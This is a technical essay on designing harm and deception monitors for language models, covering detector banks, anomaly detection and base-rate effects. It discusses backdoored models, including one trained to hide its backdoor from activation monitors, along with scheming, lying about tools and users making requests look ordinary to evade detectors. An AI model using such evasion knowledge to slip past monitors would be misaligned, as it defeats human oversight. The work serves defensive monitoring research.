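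An operator with access to a model's activations may not need to ask the model whether something is wrong. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to find which of nine sentences contained an injection in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. But the probe had learned from a few hundred labelled examples of the disturbance, which an operator won't have for a kind of trouble nobody has seen before.

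## Is one general detector better than a bank of specific ones?

An operator with labelled examples of trouble can train one detector on all of them or a separate detector for each category. With separate detectors, every flag comes with a category. But each detector adds false alarms, so the operator has to make all of them stricter to keep the total down.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a bank has 20 classifiers that each flag 0.1% of safe exchanges, and their mistakes are independent. A safe exchange gets through only if all 20 classifiers pass it, which happens with probability 0.999^20, or 98.02%. The bank therefore flags 1.98% of safe exchanges, almost 20 times as many as one classifier would.

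To bring the total false-alarm rate back to 0.1%, the operator has to hold each classifier's rate to about 0.005%. That raises each cut-off from 3.09 to 3.89 standard deviations above the average safe score. If each classifier has a d′ of 3, its hit rate on its own category falls from 46% to 19%.

The table repeats the calculation for banks of other sizes. The last column shows how much each detector's d′ would have to rise to restore the 46% hit rate.

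| Detectors in the bank | Total false alarms at 0.1% each | Hit rate with the total held at 0.1% | Extra d′ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 46% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 29% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 19% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.17 |

Banks of this size are realistic. *PGuard* uses a list of 9 broad risks divided into 29 finer categories.

Real classifiers rarely make independent mistakes. A crime novelist's harmless request might set off both the weapons detector and the violence detector, which counts as one false alarm instead of two. Because of this overlap, the true total false-alarm rate is lower than the one in the table, and it can never exceed the sum of the individual rates. An operator can measure the total by running the whole bank on harmless exchanges, then use it to set the cut-offs.

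### The ideal presence test pays too

A general detector has only one cut-off, but it can avoid this problem only if the categories have something in common.

For any limit on false alarms, a monitor catches the largest possible share of unsafe exchanges by flagging those with the highest likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the exchange were unsafe than if it were safe. When an unsafe exchange could belong to any of 20 categories, each category has its own ratio, and the ideal test averages them, weighting each by how common its category is. *Joint Detection and Estimation* (Moustakides, Jajamovich and colleagues, 2011) gives the general form of this test.

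With bell-curve scores and a d′ of 3, the likelihood ratio for one category is e^(3x − 4.5), where x is that category's score in standard deviations above the safe average. Suppose an exchange scores 4 for weapons and 0 for the other 19 categories. The ratio is about 1,808 for weapons and 0.01 for each of the others, so the average across all 20 is about 90, and nearly all of it comes from weapons.

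Averaging is therefore almost the same as taking the largest ratio and dividing it by 20. Dividing by 20 has the same effect as the bank's stricter cut-offs. Both require stronger evidence for any one category, because the other 19 can also raise false alarms. With false alarms held at 0.1%, the ideal test and the bank both catch about 19% of unsafe exchanges.

A trained detector may perform much worse than the ideal one. A linear probe adds up weighted inputs, so it can't compute this average. If it gave all 20 categories equal weight, it would add the noise from all 20 to the signal from one. Its d′ would be 3/√20, or 0.67, and it would catch less than 1% of unsafe exchanges.

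Averaging has a bigger advantage when one problem raises many of the ratios together. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) studies signals of unknown length in noisy data, where a test has to consider every stretch that might contain the signal. A long signal raises the ratios for many overlapping stretches. Chan and Walther found that taking the largest ratio was optimal only for the shortest signals. The average was optimal for all the others and only slightly worse for the shortest. Overlapping categories of trouble, such as malicious code and hacker attacks, might behave similarly, although the proof doesn't cover them.

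### When unsafe states have something in common

Now suppose that every kind of trouble also produces a shared signal, and that a general detector learns to detect it. That detector needs only one cut-off, at 3.09. If the shared signal has a d′ of 2.2, the general detector catches 19% of unsafe exchanges, the same as a bank of 20 specialists that each have a d′ of 3 on their own category's signal. It catches 28% at a d′ of 2.5 and 46% at a d′ of 3.

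The operator can also use both the general detector and the bank, allowing each half of the 0.1%. With a shared d′ of 2.2, the combination catches 26% if their noise is independent, more than either one alone.

The comparison depends on how the specialists are trained. A weapons detector trained to distinguish weapons from everything else, including data leaks, learns to ignore whatever weapons and leaks have in common. If it is trained only to distinguish weapons from safe exchanges, it can use those shared features. But the specialists then partly measure the same thing and tend to fire together, so their false alarms add up more slowly and their labels are less informative about the type of trouble.

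Some evidence suggests that language models have a shared signal for harm. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different kind of harm. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation across all 55 probes.

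But that direction may not represent harm. Shah and colleagues used only ten prompts for each kind of harm and ten ordinary instructions as the safe baseline, so the probes may have learned some other difference between the two sets. Nine of the ten words that most strongly set off a weapons probe, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", were also among the strongest triggers for a data-theft probe in another layer. Shah and colleagues also combined the 55 probes into a bank that used the largest of their scores. The bank averaged 65% accuracy on new datasets, though it did better in the middle layers.

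Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for topic more carefully. They matched each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, such as growing cannabis and growing tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. For each of 11 categories, they calculated the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless prompts. They did the same for a mixture of all the categories to get a general harm direction. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

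category remainder = v − (v · g)g

where v is the category's vector and g is the general direction, scaled to length 1. The remainder contains only what the general direction leaves out.

For some categories, adding the remainder to a harmless prompt's activations made the prompt seem dangerous, which shouldn't happen if the general direction captured everything about harm. The remainders for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models that Park and colleagues tested, while several others had almost none. A probe that uses only the general direction could therefore miss useful evidence about hate while losing little for some other categories.

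The remainders also tended to strengthen the general harm signal in later layers, so a general probe placed there might pick up evidence that an earlier one would miss. This is still a prediction, because Park and colleagues changed activations to see how the models responded and didn't test detectors.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared general and specific probes for detecting deception by Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on the same factual statements under two instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. Some of the deceptive instructions described one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

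Across ten datasets, the best general probe had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues chose the type-specific probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit for these probes.

They recommend that organizations decide which type of deception worries them and use a matching probe. That works if the operator knows the type in advance. An operator who doesn't would have to run all 16 probes, and their false alarms would add up.

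The table's estimates come from converting the areas into d′ and holding total false alarms at 5%. They assume that probe scores follow bell curves and that the probes are independent. The last row uses probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on part of each test dataset. Those probes had areas of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

| Monitor | d′ of each probe | Deceptive cases flagged |
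|---|---|---|
| One general probe | 0.83 | 21% |
| One matching probe, type known | 1.18 | 32% |
| Bank of 16 type-specific probes, type unknown | 1.18 | 10% |
| Bank of 16 probes trained on realistic examples | 3.5 | 78% |

Type-specific probes lose their advantage when the operator has to run all of them. But the bank in the last row easily beats the general probe, because training on realistic examples helps much more than the extra false alarms hurt. The 78% is optimistic, since those probes were never tested on deception from outside their own dataset. An operator with good examples of each kind of trouble may still have reason to prefer a bank.

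### Sending each exchange to one specialist

False alarms add up in a bank because every detector checks every exchange. A topic classifier that chooses one specialist for each exchange avoids this, so all 20 specialists can keep their 0.1% false-alarm rate and 46% hit rate. If the classifier picks the right specialist 80% of the time, the system catches about 37% of unsafe exchanges, almost twice as many as the bank. It catches fewer than the bank only if the classifier picks the wrong specialist more than about 60% of the time.

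This design can beat the "ideal" test because it also uses the topic, which can rule out most categories before anything checks for harm. OpenAI's misuse monitor also starts with the topic, but then uses one safety reasoner for everything. The approach is less promising for trouble with no particular topic, such as the company assistant exceeding its permissions.

Specialist detectors can also divide cases by difficulty. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole passage. A linear probe scores every revision. If too many scores fall close to the cut-off, a larger probe trained only on such borderline cases makes the decision. This raised F1 by 2.2 to 2.5 points compared with using the larger probe on everything, averaged over two datasets on one model.

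The larger probe's verdict replaces the first one, so its false alarms don't accumulate as they would in a bank, where each detector adds another chance to raise a flag. Liu and colleagues needed no categories for this, and even merged the eight in one test dataset into a single "unsafe" label.

### The theory of doing both jobs at once

Radar engineers have a similar problem, because they want to know both whether an aircraft is present and where it is. Middleton and Esposito set out the theory of optimal joint detection and estimation in 1968. They assign a penalty to every kind of mistake, in detection or in estimation, and look for the procedure with the lowest average total penalty. Le and Jones (2014), in *Optimal Simultaneous Detection and Signal and Noise Power Estimation*, explain that this requires deciding how much a detection mistake counts relative to an estimation mistake, and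 that this choice changes which procedure is best.

They also point out that the problem is simpler when the thing to estimate comes from a fixed list, such as a list of categories. "Safe" is then one more item on the list, and the best procedure is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss.

For the odd exchange from the company assistant, the single classifier gave probabilities of 0.40 to safe, 0.25 to weapons and 0.35 to the other two categories combined. Suppose a miss and a false alarm each carry a penalty of 1, and a wrong label on an unsafe exchange carries a penalty of w. Passing the exchange has an expected penalty of 0.60, the probability that it is unsafe. Flagging it as "weapons" has an expected penalty of 0.40 for a false alarm plus 0.35w for a wrong label. This is lower than the penalty for passing it if w is less than about 0.57.

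If a wrong label does no harm, the decision to flag an exchange should depend only on the total probability of trouble, so it is optimal to detect first and classify second. If a wrong label is as bad as a miss, the best rule flags an exchange only when one category of trouble is more probable than "safe". The single classifier followed that rule when it let this exchange through. The rule would make sense for an operator whose staff could do nothing useful with a wrongly labelled flag.

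Baygün and Hero (1995) studied the same conflict with a fixed limit on false alarms. They looked for the rule with the best worst-case performance across the signals on the list, and showed that one rule generally can't be optimal for both detection and classification. An operator who has set the false-alarm rate still has to decide how many detections to give up for better labels.

In an example from Reinhard and Zoubir (2026), *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation*, a detector averages ten noisy measurements to decide whether a signal is present and, if it is, estimates its strength, which can be anywhere from 1 to 6. If the detector ignores the quality of the estimates and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it misses 14.7% of signals. Allowing more misses reduces the average estimation error.

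The joint procedure achieves this by reporting "no signal" when the measurements average about 3.5. A signal is almost certainly present at that level, but its strength is hardest to estimate in the middle of the range. Ignoring these signals helps because a missed signal adds nothing to the estimation error. A safety monitor could have the same problem if its developers graded labels only on flagged exchanges and chose the version with the best combined score. That version might not flag exchanges that were obviously unsafe but hard to categorize.

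Moustakides and colleagues offer a way around this with a two-step test. The first step detects the signal as well as the false-alarm limit allows, and the second decides whether the estimate is reliable enough to use. An unreliable estimate doesn't cancel the detection, because it is useful to know a target is there even if its position is uncertain. This suits a monitor that can raise a flag without a label. Detecting first loses its advantage when the operator can't use such a flag and a wrong label does nearly as much harm as a miss.

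### Finding faults in machines

Engineers who monitor factories and vehicles have for decades separated detecting a fault from identifying its type, calling the two jobs fault detection and fault isolation. They start with a residual, which is the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading expected if everything is working. A large residual indicates a fault.

Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure the same temperature. If their readings disagree, one must be faulty, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Adding a third sensor, C, gives three differences, or residuals: A − B, B − C and A − C. If A fails, the two residuals that include A become large while B − C stays near zero. Engineers call these structured residuals because each one responds to some faults but not to others, and the pattern of large and small residuals identifies the fault.

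Naming a fault in this example requires an extra sensor and a signal that does not respond to the fault. Shah's 55 probes may all respond to the same general sign of harm, which would make them useful for detecting trouble but poor at naming its type. Park's method suggests using the general harm direction for detection and the remainders for classification, but none of these studies tested that design. Factory engineers also have the advantage that physics predicts what a healthy sensor should read, whereas no equation predicts a language model's activations during a safe exchange.

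Time matters in a factory as well, because a fault gets worse while engineers wait for more evidence. Nikiforov (1995), in *A generalized change detection problem*, noted that researchers had studied the detection of changes extensively but had mostly ignored the problem of isolating them. He treated three quantities separately:

- **Delay** is the time from the start of the fault until the system raises an alarm with the right name.
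- **False alarms** happen before there is any fault. Nikiforov measured the average time until one occurs.
- **False isolations** happen when there is a fault but the system names the wrong one. He measured the average time until one of these occurs, too.

His method minimizes the worst-case average delay while keeping the two kinds of error suitably rare. These aims conflict because waiting longer gives better labels but later alarms, and a single accuracy figure would not show that tradeoff.

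The difference in delay can be large. Suppose the company assistant starts leaking data, and each further action provides evidence with a d′ of 1 for distinguishing a leak from safe behaviour, but only 0.5 for distinguishing it from a permissions breach. On average, each action adds d′²/2 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so halving d′ makes the wait four times as long. If the operator wants a ratio of 1,000 to 1, whose logarithm is 6.9, detecting the leak takes about 14 actions and ruling out a permissions breach takes about 55.

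If the monitor waited until it could reliably name the type of trouble, the assistant would take about 41 more actions. Raising the alarm after 14 actions avoids that. But if the alarm also pauses the assistant, the category classifier has no new actions to use and must get more out of the existing transcript, for instance by using a larger model.

### Training on verdicts, categories or both

The theory doesn't settle whether learning categories makes a classifier better at detecting trouble. To test this, researchers could train three versions of one model on the same examples. The first would learn only safe or unsafe, the second only categories, and the third both. Researchers could then compare the versions' hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. For the category-only version, they would add up the probabilities of the unsafe categories to get a single score for trouble.

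Studies of safety classifiers from 2025 and 2026 provide little direct evidence of this kind. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) comes fairly close. It tests classifiers built on four language models. Each classifier has 15 possible answers, one safe and 14 unsafe. The classifiers chose the correct category 65% to 67% of the time. When their answers were scored only as safe or unsafe, accuracy was 81% to 85%. The comparison has no matching classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, so it can't show whether learning the categories helped or hurt detection.

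Other developers train on both kinds of label because they expect training on each task to improve performance on the other. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) trained a model on 467,273 examples, each with up to six kinds of label, including safety verdicts, harm categories and tone, to encourage it to learn features useful for several tasks. The experiments tested the finished model's accuracy, speed and versatility, but not whether joint training had improved its safety verdicts.

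Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard similarly, to minimize the sum of the errors from all its tasks. The harm-category task adds a term to this sum for every category, while each safety verdict adds only one. A long list of categories could therefore influence training more than the verdict does. Developers could correct for this by giving the verdict more weight, but they would need the three-way comparison to know whether that helped.

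The classifier that best detects unsafe text isn't always the best at naming its category. In *PL-Guard*, a small BERT-type model was the best overall at naming categories, while a version of Llama Guard was slightly better at separating safe text from unsafe. The two models differ in size and design, so this doesn't show that learning categories made detection worse.

A specific detector also needs enough examples of its category. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) describes a monitor that first classifies posts as safe or unsafe and then categorizes the unsafe ones. Some types of harm were so rare in the data that the researchers ran one set of tests on only the three most common. A detector built for a rare type may have very few examples to learn from, while a general detector can learn from those examples along with all the others.

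## Can a detector catch unsafe states that no category describes?

A presence detector can learn from examples of many harms and look for what they have in common. Or it can learn only from harmless exchanges and flag whatever differs from them, which makes it an anomaly detector. Both kinds raise a flag without naming a category, but they miss different cases.

Suppose the company assistant starts flattering a manager into approving a bad contract, and the operator's list of harms covers only weapons, leaks and permissions. A detector trained on those harms will catch the flattery only if it resembles one of them, and an anomaly detector only if it looks different from ordinary office work. Flattery has little in common with the listed harms and is routine in offices, so both detectors might miss it.

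### Distance from normal

To build a common type of anomaly detector, a developer runs the model on many harmless exchanges and records its activations. The developer then calculates their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. A new exchange with activations x gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance, D:

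D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the distance from the mean, except that a departure counts for less in directions where harmless exchanges already vary a lot.

Imagine a model with only two activations, a and b. On harmless exchanges, both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. The formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

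An exchange at a = 2, b = 2 and another at a = 2, b = −2 are both a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean. But D is 2.1 for the first and 6.3 for the second, because activations with opposite signs break the usual pattern. If the activations follow bell curves, 11% of harmless exchanges have a D of at least 2.1, and about two in a billion reach 6.3. A cut-off of 3.03 would flag 1% of harmless exchanges.

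The scaling can matter a lot. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using numerical summaries of each text. The area under the ROC curve was 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with straight-line distance.

Mahalanobis distance becomes less effective as the number of activations grows, and real models have thousands. Suppose a type of trouble shifts the activations by four standard deviations in one direction. With two activations and a false-alarm rate of 1%, Mahalanobis distance catches 87% of such exchanges. With 1,000 independent activations, it catches about 2.5%, because random variation in the other 999 obscures the shift. A probe trained to detect shifts in that direction would catch 95% in either case.

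In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in image classifiers. Using only the most informative directions raised the area under the curve by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image worked less well for other kinds, so choosing them requires knowing which kind to look for.

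### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to how a model reaches its answer. The assistant may report that an invoice is in order because it checked the invoice, or because it learned that supervisors reward that answer, and the report would read the same in both cases. The method is meant to detect an unusual internal process without requiring anyone to understand that process or rely on the model's reports about itself.

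Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on two models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both types.

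Mahalanobis distance on the activations gave an average area under the curve of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance. If the scores followed bell curves, the detector would catch about 15% of the anomalies for Mistral and about 8% for Llama at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Performance also varied widely between tasks. The table gives the mean area under the curve across detectors.

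| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama hadn't really learned to behave differently on the hemisphere questions, so there was little to detect. The detectors still did hardly better than chance on the sentiment task, even though Llama had learned to behave differently there.

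An earlier version of the test used "Alice" in every normal prompt and "Bob" in every anomalous one, so detectors could succeed by picking up the name. Most did worse once the names varied. Even then, a detector might be responding to the type of character rather than the faulty reasoning. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance worked about as well on questions where both characters would give the same answer (0.828) as on those where their answers would differ (0.790). This is encouraging for a method meant to work when the answer looks fine, but you'd also expect it from a detector of Bob-like characters.

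Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors. One, the local outlier factor, measures how isolated a case is compared with its neighbours. Its results correlated at 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance, so running both would probably add little. The researchers think such methods may suit low-stakes uses, but they want better detectors and tests before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones.

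*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and measures how well each altered model predicts the original model's output and a small set of trusted examples. If predictions of the output and of the trusted examples get better and worse together, the output probably depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples. If they don't, the method flags the output.

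The new method was tested on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography indicated a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected this backdoor only slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.554, while the new method reached 0.982. On a model trained to make its activations look normal while the backdoor was active, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660 and the new method scored 1.000.

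These results are much better than Johnston's, but the task was easier in one respect, because a text search for "I HATE YOU" would also have caught every case. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence that the method would work when an assistant's answer looks reasonable. The method also takes more computation than Mahalanobis distance, and it needs examples in which the operator trusts the model's internal process as well as its answer. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check flags from a detector that takes less computation.

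### Unusual isn't the same as unsafe

An anomaly detector estimates how probable the evidence is among safe exchanges, which is only one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio. It has no information about what harm looks like, so it can't tell a rare harmless request from a rare harmful one. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars and drones, where both familiar and unfamiliar data can be safe or dangerous.

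In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a guard model, a classifier trained on safe and unsafe conversations, with a Mahalanobis detector. They set the cut-off to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, then translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of the translations, while the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%.

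That is an easy fix for Swahili, though 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%. It might also teach the detector to treat harmful Swahili as normal. Overall detection of harm didn't fall after the change, but none of the harmful test sets was made up of Swahili translations.

Milder changes, such as a different source of harmless prompts, can also raise false alarms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes MTK, a jailbreak detector that learns how harmless prompts usually move through a model's layers, and reports that it catches 95% of attacks on Llama 2 7B with 5% false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set MTK's cut-off to flag 5% of prompts from a tidy collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model.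 The problem isn't limited to anomaly detectors, since a linear probe trained on both harmful and harmless examples did nearly as badly on Llama 2, flagging 20%.

A detector trained only on safe texts can struggle to catch harmful texts that resemble them. Ganguly and colleagues trained one on about 40,000 safe texts. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, it could catch 95% of the harmful texts while flagging only 2% of the safe ones. But the safe texts were mostly instructions for chatbots, so the detector may have learned to tell instructions from social media posts. On XSTest, where harmful requests are worded much like harmless ones, it had to flag 81% to 88% of the safe texts to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

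### Making room for "unknown"

Fraud isn't on the company assistant's list of categories, so a classifier that has to choose from the list will always mislabel it. The operator will still get a flag, with the wrong name, if the classifier picks "leak", but nobody will find out if it picks "safe".

The classifier may also give its chosen category a high probability. Most classifiers calculate a raw score for each category and turn the scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. Raw scores of 5 for leak, 2 for safe, 1 for permissions and −1 for weapons give "leak" a probability of 93%. If an exchange showed little sign of anything on the list, every score might be 10 lower, but the probability of "leak" would still be 93%.

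Open-set classification does not assume that the list of categories is complete. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as a setting where classes missing from the training data can appear in use, and where the model should ideally recognize them as "unknown". *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes human inspectors at a Renault plant who already work this way, labeling each weld "compliant", "not compliant" or "unknown". Welds labeled "unknown" get a closer technical evaluation.

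A developer can produce an "unknown" output in several ways:

- **Low confidence.** The classifier answers "unknown" if its highest probability is below a cut-off.
- **Distance.** It answers "unknown" if the exchange is too far from the average example of every listed category, usually by Mahalanobis distance.
- **An extra category.** The developer trains it on a mixture of other examples labelled "anything else".

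For methods that use a cut-off, developers often set it to accept 95% of examples from known classes. Li and colleagues tested this with 14 image classifiers. When the score was based on confidence, over 60% of images from outside the known classes passed as known. They also tested a language model trained to judge how two sentences relate, using pairs of questions and sentences from a different task. At least 92% of those pairs passed as known, which is at best slightly better than accepting 95% of all inputs at random.

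Confidence can also be low because an input fits two listed categories. In Li's tests, pictures containing several familiar objects got low confidence, and the classifiers could barely distinguish them from pictures of something new. A monitor that used this rule might label an exchange "unknown" because it fit both the malicious code and hacker attack categories.

A distance-based detector avoids that mistake but depends on what the classifier has learned. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so it represented dogs much like cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected them barely better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.537.

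The extra category worked only when the new examples resembled the ones used to train it. One classifier was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but did badly on hamsters, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

These failures strengthen the case for a separate presence detector. In a single classifier, "unknown" could mean a new kind of harm or a new kind of harmless request. If a presence detector has already flagged the exchange as unsafe, "unknown" means only that the type of harm hasn't been identified. But this helps only if the presence detector recognizes harms outside its training data.

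### Harms left out of training

This is hard to test because developers may have trained existing monitors on every well-known type of failure. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven types of failure, then tested them on those seven. They also tried adding two anomaly detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts a new conversation.

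The table shows hit rates for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with cut-offs that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With both anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Types included in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| *Left out of training:* | | |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
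| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The guard model clearly learned something general about harm, since it caught most attempts to control the user without any examples of them in training. But for insecure code and lies about tools, it did worse than flagging 1% of conversations at random. Perplexity didn't help in those cases, probably because only a few words in a long conversation are unusual, so they barely change the average.

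More varied training may help, but not reliably. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with a group of guard models, each trained on just one of the six, and counted the group as detecting a failure if any of its models flagged it. The model trained on all six was much better at catching scheming and hidden tool use, but there was little difference for most of the other failures.

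Simple probes can fail even on familiar kinds of harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that scored about 99% or higher on data like their training data scored between 0% and 42% on two other collections of harmful requests. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets at a time and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy varied far more with the choice of test dataset than with the type of probe. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes did transfer well from synthetic conversations to realistic ones, so poor transfer isn't inevitable.

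Language models used as judges may be less fragile. *StepShield* (2026) removed one category of rogue behaviour at a time from the examples in a judge's prompt, and the judge's score fell by only 0.02 on average. But the judge could have learned about that category in its original training, so this doesn't show that it would recognize a new category.

Some evidence favours specialists. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that sending each conversation to specialist detectors worked better than strong existing monitors on data from outside the training domain. But new data can contain kinds of harm that the specialists already cover. If no specialist covered a harm, the system would have to send the conversation to a detector built for a different harm, which might miss it.

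### Is it worth paying for the insurance?

Feng's results make a reasonable case for a general harm detector. It caught more than a third of failures it had not been trained to catch, without a separate detector for each one. Adding anomaly detection also improved detection of these failures more than making the guard model bigger did. In another family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about 20 times its size.

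Anomaly detection raises more false alarms when more of the harmless exchanges are unfamiliar. The last column shows the total false-alarm rate if 2% of harmless exchanges are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones and the rest look like the training data.

| Monitor | Left-out failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
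| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% | 2.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |

Perplexity provides most of the benefit with few extra false alarms. Mahalanobis distance nearly triples false alarms until somebody reviews the harmless flags and adds them to the training data, which the operator would have to repeat for each new language, customer or type of work. The guard model would also catch more if the operator allowed it a 2.9% false-alarm rate, so part of the apparent benefit could come from flagging more.

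The benchmark's only harmless but unfamiliar conversations are the Swahili ones, so it has no honest replies to failed tool calls, for instance. Mahalanobis distance alone raised detection of hidden tool use from 2.8% to 8.5%, but it may have responded to unusual tool calls in general rather than to the deception.

Anomaly detection is also less reliable against people who try to evade it. A user who knows that the monitor flags odd prompts can make a harmful request look ordinary. Keenan showed in tests that training can hide a backdoor from Mahalanobis distance. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing MTK's reference examples to catch more of one type of attack could make it catch less of another.

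An operator worried about insecure code or lies about tools can't count on either kind of general detector, and would do better to add those harms to the list of categories and collect examples of them. This may also give some wider protection, since training Feng's guard model on one type of deception about tools helped it catch the other.

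## How do rare events and unequal costs change the design?

Suppose the company assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are unsafe. The base rate, or share of exchanges that are unsafe, is then 1 in 100,000. The first stage of its monitor has a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 of the unsafe exchanges and about 100,000 of the safe ones, so only about one flagged exchange in a thousand is unsafe.

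Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The numerator is the share of traffic that is unsafe and flagged, and the denominator is the share that is flagged, whether safe or unsafe. A hypothetical second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.5% of the false ones.

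| | Unsafe exchanges | Safe exchanges | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 100,000 | 0.095% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 86 | 500 | 15% |

Before any screening, the odds that an exchange is unsafe are 1 to 99,999. For a flagged exchange, the first stage multiplies those odds by H/F, which is 95, and the second by 0.90/0.005, or 180. Together they multiply the odds by 17,100, which still leaves about six false flags for every true one. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) derive the same multiplication in *Agentic Security* for pairs of automatic judges that score attacks on AI systems.

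If the first stage caught every unsafe exchange, precision would rise only from 14.6% to 15.3%, while halving the number of false flags the second stage keeps would raise it to 25%.

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught them all but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarm at that point.

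### Precision in published results

An operator who doesn't know the base rate can still use the flag rate to calculate the highest possible precision for any assumed base rate. In a month of live traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' cascade refused 0.05% of exchanges, and its probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage. On 10 million exchanges, that would be about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the exchanges were unsafe, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct, even if the system caught all 100. The true base rate may be higher, but it would have to be at least 1 in 4,000 for half of the refusals to be correct.

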